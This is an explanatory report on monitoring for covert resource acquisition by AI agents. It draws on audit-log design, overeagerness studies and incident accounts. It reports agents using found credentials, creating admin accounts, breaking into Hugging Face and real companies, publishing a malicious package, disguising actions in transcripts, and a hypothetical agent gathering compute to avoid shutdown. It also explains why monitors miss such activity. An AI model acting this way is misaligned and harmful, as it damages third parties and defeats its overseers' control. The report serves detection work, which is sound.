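# Detecting covert resource acquisition by AI agents in normal traffic

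## What covert acquisition is and why it resembles ordinary work

An AI agent covertly acquires resources when it obtains computing power, credentials, accounts or money beyond its authorisation, without the people responsible knowing. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling tools and services, often over many steps. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a loop in which the agent receives an objective, plans, acts through outside tools, checks the result and repeats until it reaches the goal. Most of what agents request is legitimate. An agent that tests a program needs a machine to run it on, and an agent that publishes code needs a key to the place where the code is stored. Monitoring for covert acquisition means finding a few bad requests in that traffic, even though they are often identical to legitimate ones in every field.

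### A coding agent and the entries it leaves

An imaginary company runs a web shop and uses a coding agent to fix reported bugs. The agent is allowed to start small test machines at the company's cloud provider and to read two keys, one for the code repository and one for the test database. Its instructions prohibit issuing new keys, opening accounts or touching the live shop.

The agent does each step of the work through API calls, which are structured requests from one program to another ("start one machine of this size"). With each call it presents a credential (a password, key or token) that proves to the service who is asking and what they may do. Calls that create machines, grant permissions or issue credentials go to the control plane, the part of a cloud service that manages everything else in it. *Logging management events*, from the documentation of the cloud provider Amazon Web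 Services, divides control plane operations into read events, which only return information, and write events, which change something. Starting a machine is a write event, logged as RunInstances.

That log is the audit log, a service's record of which identity made which request, when and with what result. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* lists the fields of an entry, including the identity, the action, the time, the network address and software the request came from, the request's parameters, the service's response if the action changed something, and an error message if the service refused. So when the coding agent starts a test machine, the log gains an entry with the agent's identity, the action RunInstances, the time, the build server's address and the details of the new machine. No field records the reason for the request. The closest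 substitute is tags, which are labels on resources and identities that customers can have AWS add to the entries in some log stores.

Other logs need not record purpose either. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards agency, lists six things an audit record must establish: the type of event, when it occurred, where it occurred, its source, its outcome and the identities involved. NIST's August 2025 update did not change the list. Organisations may add other information, including purpose, but the basic control does not require it.

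### Three tests, and some near misses

An event counts as covert acquisition when it adds resources or access, exceeds the agent's authorisation, and is unknown to the people responsible.

Authorisation is narrower than permission. The cloud service checks only whether a credential has permission to start a machine. The shop's agent has that permission, but is authorised to use it only for tests. If the agent starts a machine for something else, the service allows the request even though the agent has overstepped its authorisation. Often nobody has written down where the authorisation ends, and *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) gives an idea of how much that matters. The researchers took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had the model under test continue the work while a second model played the user and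 the computer. In one scenario, the agent had to edit a file but got a read-only error. The three models in the study tried to get round the lock in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. When the researchers added a written rule against editing such files or changing their permissions, two of the models stopped entirely, while the third, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, still triggered the check in 13 sessions. A locked file is not a resource in the sense used here, but it can be just as unclear whether an agent may use a spare key or an idle machine. If no one has stated a limit, a monitor has nothing to compare the action with.

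The requirement of added resources or access covers more than spending. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, treat the acquisition of a machine, key or account as an access-control event, and two of their examples show why a budget is a poor guide to what an agent has acquired. A task limited to one active worker can end up with four at no cost, and a key that came with a purchase can still work after the purchase is refunded. Zhu and Wang exclude ordinary tool installation unless it creates something like an outside account or a credential, which is a sensible boundary here too.

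The people who must know about an acquisition are those who could have refused it, and a log entry that nobody has read does not count as knowledge. In another of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the agent has to publish some code, but its own credential no longer works and a colleague's valid one is in a nearby file. Depending on the model, the agent used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 sessions out of 100. In one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that switching accounts might be risky, switched anyway, submitted the code under the colleague's name and switched back. The simulated user noticed afterwards and objected. The agent then used the colleague's account again to withdraw the submission, and the colleague had no say in either use.

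Some similar cases need different treatment. If the shop's agent starts ten test machines when two would be enough, and its limits allow ten, the company has wasted money on a permitted purchase. If the agent starts a machine in the live shop's account by mistake and reports this in its summary, the act is unauthorised and somebody should undo it, but it isn't covert.

Acquisition is covert if the responsible people don't know about it, whether or not the agent meant to hide it. In one of the locked-file sessions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra removed a protection that it had correctly identified as deliberate, described each step as a routine permission repair, and never mentioned the unlocking to the user again. Lim and Neo point out that someone reading the log would see a file being fixed. They call this overeagerness, meaning surprising and sometimes reckless action in pursuit of the user's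 own goal, and distinguish it from scheming, in which a model works towards a different goal. The user is equally uninformed in both cases, so a definition that required proof of intent would exclude many events that a company would want to know about.

### Requests that look alike

Starting a machine is a common part of operations in many cloud environments, according to *Instance* (2021), an entry in the US non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques and detection data. The entry advises against viewing such events in isolation. The table pairs each of five acquisitions from the running example with a legitimate request that can produce the same log entry.

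| Covert acquisition | Legitimate request with a matching entry | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts a machine for work outside its task | The agent starts a machine to run the shop's tests | Which task the machine serves |
| The agent's role is wider than its instructions, and it issues an extra key | A maintenance script under the same role issues a key to replace an expiring one | Who will hold the key, and what for |
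| The agent uses a colleague's key that it found in a file | The colleague uses the key | Who, or what, presented the key |
| The agent opens a trial account with an outside testing service | The agent opens the same account because an engineer asked for it | Whether anyone approved |
| The agent sends requests to a paid AI model on another team's key | The other team's program sends its usual requests | Whose work the bill pays for |

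Covert acquisition does not always match ordinary work exactly. An agent may use a colleague's key at an odd hour or from an unfamiliar address, and detectors rely on such differences. A trial account can be harder to detect because the record is with the outside service and may not appear in the company's own log.

In every row the difference lies in purpose and authorisation, which the entry does not record, so reading it more carefully will not help. Zhu and Wang prove a formal version of this point. The same authorised request to create a machine can return one with a narrow right to read the task's own data, or one attached to a much broader identity. Since identical records can stand for different resources, a monitor restricted to the transaction side (the order, the payment and the permission to make the call) cannot soundly decide whether the agent may use what came back. An AWS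 entry contains more than a receipt because it includes the service's response, which may reveal the role the new machine received, but it still does not show whether the task called for that role.

When an agent uses a key it has found, it is also hard to tell who is acting. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for tying agents' credentials to hardware, lists missing attribution among the recurring failures in incidents involving coding agents and developer credentials: services cannot distinguish an agent's actions from those of its human, and nothing binds an action to the person who authorised it. There are many keys to find, since a survey cited in the paper counted 28.65 million newly leaked secrets on public GitHub in 2025. Of 24,008 secrets in the configuration files that connect AI models to tools, 2,117 were valid.

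The missing information can in principle come from other sources. MITRE suggests that a company's change procedures tag expected actions with a known identifier, so that actions without one stand out. Provenance records go further by linking each action to a task and a person.

### Where the activity comes from

The same five acquisitions can come from an agent that overreaches while pursuing its task, an agent that an outsider has hijacked, or an outsider's own agent using stolen keys.

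An agent can overreach without an attacker. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025), a study of the standard many agents use to reach their tools, calls this the helpful agent as inadvertent adversary. The agent issues well-formed calls and follows the available policies, but the calls combine to produce a result nobody wanted. OpenAI's report on its GPT-5.6 models, cited by Lim and Neo, describes a model that copied access tokens to a remote computer to restart a stalled job, when the user had asked only to keep the job alive. According to OpenAI's timeline, one of its agents recovered 14 publicly exposed credentials for the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The company described the models as acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

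In a more worrying variant, the agent pursues something other than its task. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent inside an AI laboratory that gains extra computing power over several weeks through legitimate-looking resource requests, because an upcoming evaluation might lead to its shutdown. Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that no real incident of this kind had been confirmed. To a monitor, the scenario resembles overreach, because in both cases a company's own agent is using its own identity to request the sort of thing it usually requests.

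In a hijack, an outsider supplies the instructions. The outsider may plant them in material the agent reads, such as a support ticket or an email, or may control a tool server the agent relies on. Errico and colleagues count these two attackers as separate adversaries. *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a case in which a malicious web page led a group of cooperating agents to steal credentials.

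An agent run by an outsider has no role in the company and gets in with a leaked or stolen key. Unit 42 notes that once an agent has valid credentials, it operates as a legitimate user. It cites the espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work for a state-sponsored group. Bollinger and colleagues exclude such cases from their study because a human directs the AI and is the real threat actor.

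Evidence about the resource itself carries over best from one of these cases to the others. A new machine with unexpectedly broad permissions is worth checking no matter who requested it. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Modify Cloud Compute Infrastructure* (2025) includes unexpected permission changes on new machines among its warning signs, along with machine creation from unusual locations or by new and rarely used accounts. Signs based on location and account history carry over poorly because they indicate an outsider, while the shop's agent, whether overreaching or hijacked, works from its usual server under its usual name. Bollinger and colleagues similarly conclude that traces in the infrastructure are less useful for agents that an institution has deployed itself, because all their access is authorised.

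A company can keep transcripts of its own agents, which record their actions and sometimes their written reasoning. These transcripts can provide evidence of both overreach and hijacking. In a hijack, the transcript may contain the planted instruction. In a case of overreach, the company has only the task and the agent's remarks to go on, such as DeepSeek's note about the risk of switching accounts. The company has no transcript for an outsider's agent, but that agent's requests also don't belong to any of the company's tasks, which is a useful clue if the company links requests to tasks.

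Unit 42 warns that detection tuned to human attackers works poorly against agents that chain actions across services in seconds. But that speed is a weak clue to covert acquisition at a company that runs its own agents, because their harmless traffic moves just as fast.

### Rare events in heavy traffic

Evaluating a monitor for covert acquisition requires three rates. The detection rate is the share of real cases that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that raise one. The base rate is the share of all monitored events that are covert acquisition. It depends on the traffic and the agents in it, so improving the detector doesn't change it.

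Most of the traffic is routine. In AWS's service for managing encryption keys, everyday operations such as encrypting and decrypting typically make up more than 99 per cent of events. Covert acquisition is probably far rarer in ordinary company traffic than the 1 to 6 sessions in 100 that Lim and Neo reported, because they steered every session towards a rejected credential and a tempting substitute, which most working sessions do not offer. Their figure is also an uncertain guide to what an agent does after seeing a stray key, because in some runs the agent never came across the colleague's credential. At a very low base rate, even a monitor that rarely flags harmless events can raise many more false alarms than true ones.

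## Recorded incidents and what gave them away

Only a few companies have described real cases in enough detail to show what an agent obtained, when the first sign appeared and when somebody acted. The first sign usually came well before anyone acted, and the alarm that finally prompted action was often about something other than the acquisition, such as odd network traffic or a crashed server.

### ROME's mining traffic

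*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Alibaba on its agent model ROME, describes the simplest case. Alibaba was training ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and the training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. In some attempts the agent mined cryptocurrency on processors assigned to its training, and in one it opened a connection from an Alibaba cloud machine to an outside address, though its tasks called for neither.

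The first alerts came from Alibaba's cloud firewall, which flagged attempts to reach internal systems and traffic from the training servers that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team took this for an ordinary security fault, such as a misconfigured network rule or an outside break-in. But the alerts recurred across different training runs, with no obvious pattern in their timing. When the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent had called tools and run code.

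The processors already belonged to the training job, so a monitor would have had no new request for computing power to flag. The way the agent used them triggered the alarm. The firewall could identify only the server, so the researchers needed the training records to trace the activity to the agent.

### OpenAI's agents before the July compromise

The OpenAI case is much larger, and the company has published a technical report on it with a timeline. The agents ran in sandboxes, the isolated environments where OpenAI trains and tests models. Many had no direct internet access but could fetch software packages from an internal server running Artifactory, and they all logged in to it with the same credential. In May, agents that could not reach files they needed for their tasks began leaving notes on that server asking other agents for help, creating what OpenAI calls a message board.

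Agents soon began using other people's credentials. On 13 May, an agent looking for a missing file used a Hugging Face user's publicly exposed access token. On 26 May, other agents found six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository and a small web application on Hugging Face. In both cases the agents went through a web gateway OpenAI had provided. The May requests left a record, since OpenAI can date several of them to the minute, but its report mentions no alert about the tokens. OpenAI has found no link between the 26 May activity and the July compromise.

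At about that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. This was more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

On 26 June, agents taking a test called ExploitGym obtained an administrator credential for the package server and created two administrator accounts. ExploitGym measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI runs it with some safeguards turned off so that the result reflects the model's full ability. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, not about the accounts. In a port sweep, a program tries many network ports to see which services answer.

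The responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the package server as a message board and a route through the network. The staff on call still advised that the evaluation did not have to stop, a decision featured prominently in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI does not give their reasons, but they may have thought the test explained the alert, since a test of hacking skill is supposed to produce hacking. That would not explain the agents' use of the package server, which was there to supply software and was not one of the test's targets.

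The administrator accounts lasted nine days. Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the package server and crashed it, which set off another alert on 5 July. While restoring the service, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken administrator control. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt one running early on 6 July. The cybersecurity evaluations resumed the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response still did not understand that the message board existed or why it mattered, although responders had seen it on 27 June. If the server had not crashed, the administrator accounts might have lasted longer.

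### The weekend at Hugging Face

Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, this time through the rebuilt server. On 9 July they found a leaked credential for somebody's account at another service, which OpenAI does not name, and began using the account for storage. On 10 July one agent found the 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials mentioned earlier and posted them on a new message board.

The compromise of Hugging Face's own systems began on Saturday 11 July. At 04:38 UTC, an agent obtained configuration data from a production server, and within half an hour agents had posted live production credentials on the message board. By Monday they had run code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, gained administrator access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal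 messaging.

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and that about 700 joined the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched in these experiments never took part.

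Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. Its timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), runs from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. A summary of it by noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, lists 1,135 actions on 10 July, when the agents were mostly looking around, and 7,677 on 11 July, when they got in. It would have been better to stop the agents on 10 July, but there was less activity to detect that day.

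Accounts of how Hugging Face noticed the compromise differ in emphasis. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits a system in which a language model sorts security signals, and says that correlating several signals revealed the compromise. Citing the later timeline, noze reports that several security tools had produced signals, but the alerts were rated too low in severity and nobody connected them during the attack. The training company SANS, drawing on a debrief that Hugging Face gave to security leaders, adds that the alerts arrived over a weekend and that nobody on call was paged. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of a post-mortem on the incident, writes on SANS's site that the early probes each fell below the threshold for escalation.

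These accounts are compatible if the correlation came late. About 58 hours passed between the first disclosure of production data and the last recorded action, which came after the security team had cut network access. Even so, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion before hearing from OpenAI. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whose agent or which model.

The company also had trouble working out what the agents had taken. According to noze, a simple scan of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that responders eventually recovered, because the agents had encoded the rest.

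### The alert of 19 July

OpenAI did not detect the Hugging Face compromise while it was happening. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the public disclosure, but only as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.

At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related API calls from the package server's roles. A role is a set of permissions that a program can take on, and identity-related calls include requests to check what a role may do or to issue it a new credential. Of all OpenAI's alarms, this one came closest to detecting resource acquisition itself, because it concerned the use of permissions. The earlier alarms concerned network scanning and an outage.

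Six days after the Hugging Face compromise ended, agents in new evaluation runs set off an alarm by expanding their access inside OpenAI's own systems. Some of them ran on a different unreleased model and had regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left on the package server. This activity was not part of the Hugging Face compromise, but the alarm led OpenAI to discover its own role in that break-in.

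The agents kept acquiring access after the alert. At 14:43 they were using stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud store, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. At 16:48 an agent created another administrator account. In OpenAI's public cloud account, agents also created load balancers, which pass incoming internet traffic to internal machines. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. Over the next hours they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

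On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files from the outside account that the agents had used for storage. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account. The connection became clear once the two companies compared their evidence.

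By then, 23 days had passed since the port-sweep alert and more than nine weeks since the first use of an exposed token. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

### How far the reconstruction can be trusted

Three researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Because there was so much material, they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity. The training incidents in May and the events of 19 July were outside their scope, so the public account of those depends on OpenAI alone.

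The transcripts were not entirely reliable. METR found that agents had disguised some of their actions in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. These findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different records. Either way, transcripts that agents can alter are weaker evidence than logs they cannot access.

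OpenAI and Hugging Face describe agents that wanted the solutions to the test, while METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. This disagreement makes little difference for monitoring, because neither aim gave the agents authority to take another company's credentials.

In OpenAI's data, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to succeed, much as Lim and Neo's did. If a run has been failing for a long time, that could be a reason to look at its requests more carefully, though it is not evidence of acquisition.

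### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar incidents. By 24 July it had identified three, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

In each incident, a Claude model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic's evaluation partner Irregular had supplied the environments. According to its instructions, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic therefore regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. They still count as covert acquisition, because the owners of the systems had not authorised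 it and the people running the evaluation did not know about it.

The incident Anthropic judged most serious involved Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional company in the exercise had the same name as a real website. In four runs the model had difficulty reaching the intended target and broke into the real company's systems. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data.

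In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 spent a good deal of effort on getting accounts. It needed an email address to publish a software package on PyPI, Python's public package registry. It tried to get a phone number to register an address, then tried to get money to pay for the number, but failed at both. It eventually found an email provider that did not require a phone number, opened accounts there and at PyPI, and published a malicious package, which ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company. The model collected the company's credentials and used them to enter more of its infrastructure.

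An internal research model caused the third incident. It could not reach its fictional target either. It scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application, where it found credentials. Later in the run it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

There were signs of this at the time. Machines that should have had no internet connection were exchanging traffic with real companies. Opus 4.7 also recognised in its reasoning, in all four of its runs, that the system was real, but carried on. Early in its run, Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Anthropic accepts that monitoring the evaluation logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

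Nobody acted on those signs. The earliest of the three incidents dates from April, about three months before the search. The two affected companies that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, by far the fastest response in any of these cases, but the removal did not lead Anthropic to the run that had produced the package. An outside service may detect an agent's account or upload but have no easy way to tell whose agent it was.

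The search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and six of them, or about one in 23,500, contained one of the incidents. This is only a rough guide to a base rate, because the runs were hacking exercises and the search had missed a case.

The missing case was from January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system, again during a cybersecurity evaluation. It went unnoticed for about seven months. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the first review had left out a batch of affected transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while collecting material for METR. Infosecurity Magazine instead reports that Anthropic's AI-driven search had missed the case. The difference matters to anyone designing such a search, because an incomplete collection of transcripts needs a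 different fix from a search that misses incidents in the transcripts it has.

Anthropic disclosed the fourth case on 9 September. All four occurred in evaluations built by the same partner, and a much wider scan, of 481 million transcripts, found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

### Milder cases and a controlled test

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had given the model internet access deliberately rather than by mistake. In such a test, outbound traffic is not suspicious in itself, so a monitor has to judge what the agent is doing online.

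On 9 October 2026, Anthropic described a group of less serious cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude models had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended, mostly by working around a restriction when they should have stopped. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Fortune reported that in July Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. This was not resource acquisition, since sending a tip does not give an agent any new resource, but as in other incidents, there was a delay. The police complained that the tip had taken two months to detect and report.

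According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and recorded whether its models used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

That is a large improvement, and in some ways the test is better evidence than the incidents, because Anthropic chose the scenarios in advance and counted the runs in which nothing happened. But the test's figures, like Lim and Neo's, come from staged opportunities and are not base rates for company traffic. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic warns that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

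### What the record leaves out

All these cases come from training, evaluation or a developer's internal use, and no comparable case from a customer's deployment appears to be public. Such cases are probably rarer in deployment, because customers mostly don't ask agents to break into computers and commercial products come with safeguards that the developers had switched off in these tests. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software of its commercial coding product. It found that the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall to less than 1 per cent of its level under the lighter research instructions.

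Customers run far more agents than the developers do in any one experiment, and few customers could search their transcripts as Anthropic did. They may also prefer not to publish what they find. The developers' own detailed reports cover only some of the known incidents. According to The Decoder, METR's Frontier Risk Report documents dozens more across the major AI companies.

The record contains only detected cases, which distorts what can be learned from it. Mining traffic, a port sweep, an overloaded server and unusual identity calls set off the alarms at Alibaba and OpenAI. When OpenAI's agents used exposed tokens in May, they caused no such disturbance, and the incident might never have become public if the July compromise had not led to an investigation. Quiet acquisitions are therefore probably underrepresented. The known detection delays are probably also shorter than those across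 all cases, since the cases with the longest delays may still be undetected.

### The cases compared

Delays in the table run from the acquisition until someone recognised it or acted to stop it, unless the entry gives another starting point.

| Case and setting | What the agents obtained | First available signal | Signal acted on, and by whom | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, training at Alibaba | Processors for mining and a connection to an outside address | Firewall alerts on mining-like traffic | The same alerts, after Alibaba's researchers matched them with the agent's tool calls | Unknown |
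| Exposed tokens, OpenAI research runs, May 2026 | Use of Hugging Face users' tokens, a repository and a web application | Requests through OpenAI's web gateway from 13 May | None at the time; OpenAI reported the activity after investigating the July compromise | More than nine weeks |
| OpenAI's package server, evaluation, 26 June | An administrator credential and two administrator accounts | Port-sweep alert on 27 June | Outage alert on 5 July, by OpenAI's responders | Nine days |
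| Hugging Face compromise, as seen by Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Production credentials, administrator-level access, private data and code | Low-severity alerts and weak probes | Correlated signals, by Hugging Face's security team | About 58 hours to the last recorded action |
| Hugging Face compromise, as seen by OpenAI | The same | Disallowed internet access, seen about 26 May, and the alert of 27 June | Alert on identity-related API calls on 19 July, then matching credentials on 20 July, by OpenAI's responders | Nine days from the first production access |
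| OpenAI's own cloud systems, evaluation, 19 July | 956 secrets, an administrator account and load balancers | Alert on identity-related API calls at 12:03 | The same alert, by OpenAI's responders | Five and a half hours from the alert |
| Anthropic's first three incidents, evaluations, from April 2026 | Credentials, database access, and email and PyPI accounts | Unexpected internet traffic and the models' written reasoning | Transcript search from 23 July, by Anthropic | About three months for the earliest |
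| Anthropic's fourth incident, evaluation, January 2026 | Access to a third party's system | The run's transcript | Review of further transcripts in August, by Anthropic | About seven months |

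## How many false alarms a monitor can afford

Some recorded incidents set off early alerts that staff misread or that tools rated too low. A more sensitive monitor would have given those alerts more weight, but it would also have raised more alarms about harmless work for reviewers to check. How many false alarms an organisation can handle depends on how rare real cases are, how often the monitor is wrong and how much time the reviewers have.

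### Deriving alarm precision

For a single monitored event, C means that the event is covert acquisition, and A means that the monitor raises an alarm about it. The bar in expressions such as P(A | C) means "given that".

- b = P(C) is the base rate.
- d = P(A | C) is the detection rate.
- f = P(A | not C) is the false-alarm rate.
- P(C | A) is the alarm precision, the probability of a real case given an alarm.

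An event is a real case and raises an alarm with probability b × d. It is harmless and raises an alarm with probability (1 − b) × f. Every alarm is either true or false, so precision is the true alarms divided by all alarms. This is Bayes' rule:

P(C | A) = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

When real cases are rare, 1 − b is almost 1, so there are about b × d / f true alarms for each false one. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate f must be about as small as b × d. A monitor for one-in-a-million events needs a false-alarm rate of roughly one in a million. Better detection cannot make up for a much higher false-alarm rate, because raising detection from 50 to 100 per cent only doubles the true alarms, while a poorly chosen threshold can multiply the false ones by a thousand.

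### Axelsson's small network

Axelsson applied this formula to computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alarm by the accuracy of the test and forget how rare the condition is. Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is right 99 per cent of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill.

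The network in the article has a few dozen computers and produces 1,000,000 audit records a day. Axelsson assumes two intrusions a day that leave ten records each, so 20 records in a million, or 2 in 100,000, belong to an intrusion. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the formula gives

0.00002 / (0.00002 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.67

so about 67 per cent of alarms are real. If the detection rate drops to 70 per cent, precision only falls to 58 per cent. But if the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, precision drops to about 2 per cent even with perfect detection.

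Axelsson treats ten records as one event, which makes 100,000 events a day. At the lower false-alarm rate, the security officer gets one false alarm and two real ones a day. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, that is half an hour's work. At the higher rate, the officer gets 100 false alarms and two real ones, which would take 17 hours a day.

A monitor's overall accuracy does not show any of this, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would correctly classify 99.998 per cent of the records on this network.

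Axelsson compared the requirement with published tests of detectors. Several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, though the best came close to meeting the requirement. Those tests are more than 25 years old, and Axelsson described the assumed number of intrusions as subjective. Axelsson also predicted that the base rate would fall, because computers would produce more and more audit data without a matching rise in intrusions. That prediction has held up better, and *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, still lists the base-rate problem among the main causes of alert fatigue.

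### Ten million agent sessions

Nobody has published a base rate for covert resource acquisition by agents in ordinary company traffic, so these numbers are only illustrative. If a company runs 10 million agent sessions a month and ten of them contain a real case, a monitor that detects 90 per cent of real cases will catch nine a month on average, whatever its false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate per session | False alarms a month | Real cases caught | Alarm precision | Review time at ten minutes an alarm |
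|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) | 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% | 1,668 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% | 168 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 9 | 8% | 18 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 9 | 47% | 3 hours |

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the company needs about ten full-time reviewers to find nine cases. With a false-alarm rate of one in a million, one person can do the work in a morning.

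A reviewer can dismiss a routine alarm in ten minutes but probably needs more time to judge a long run. In the runs behind Anthropic's four incidents, Claude worked for 10 to 34 hours, and two of the transcripts contain roughly 1,900 and 2,100 actions.

Reviewers' time sets one limit on false alarms. A full-time reviewer has about 160 hours a month, enough for 960 alarms, so a company with one reviewer can handle a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,500. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), operators do base the rate on review capacity rather than a target for precision. The paper cites an experimental set-up in which people could review 2 per cent of an agent's runs. For this company, that would mean reviewing 200,000 sessions a month, which would take more than 33,000 hours.

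Reviewers' trust sets a stricter limit. Axelsson assumed that a security officer could tolerate about half of all alarms being false. No experiments had tested this in computer security, but studies of plant operators suggested that most would have stopped trusting the system by that point. For at least half its alarms to be real, the company's monitor could raise no more than nine false alarms a month, or just under one per million sessions, which is about a hundredth of the limit set by one reviewer's hours.

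### What security teams live with

Precision is usually far below Axelsson's 50 per cent in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems and investigate alerts. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 people from seven centres. The 99 per cent in the title is one lead analyst's estimate, and the analyst added that "we still have to look at them". The survey figures varied widely. One respondent found a real threat in 1 of every 100 alerts investigated, and another in 50 of every 200.

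Most of these alarms were what the analysts call benign triggers, meaning the rule worked as designed but the activity had a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule that reports every vulnerable version of Java will keep firing at a company that has chosen to keep using one. Other rules are too broad. One company set off an alarm for a database attack whenever it sold a "drop table", apparently a piece of folding furniture, because the same words form a database command.

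Benign triggers are likely to be common in monitoring for covert acquisition too. A rule that flags new access keys will correctly flag a maintenance script that replaces an expiring key. This still counts as a false alarm, and recognising new keys more accurately would not prevent it.

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115.6 million network alerts recorded at a US supercomputing centre from 2018 to 2022. Later in that period, when the centre had better rules and automatic blocking, it still received about 25,000 alerts a day. At least 49 per cent were benign triggers and 27 per cent came from failed attacks. Only 1,114 of 14.4 million alerts, about 1 in 13,000, came from successful attacks. The address that triggered alerts on the most days was an undocumented scanner that a staff member had set up for testing.

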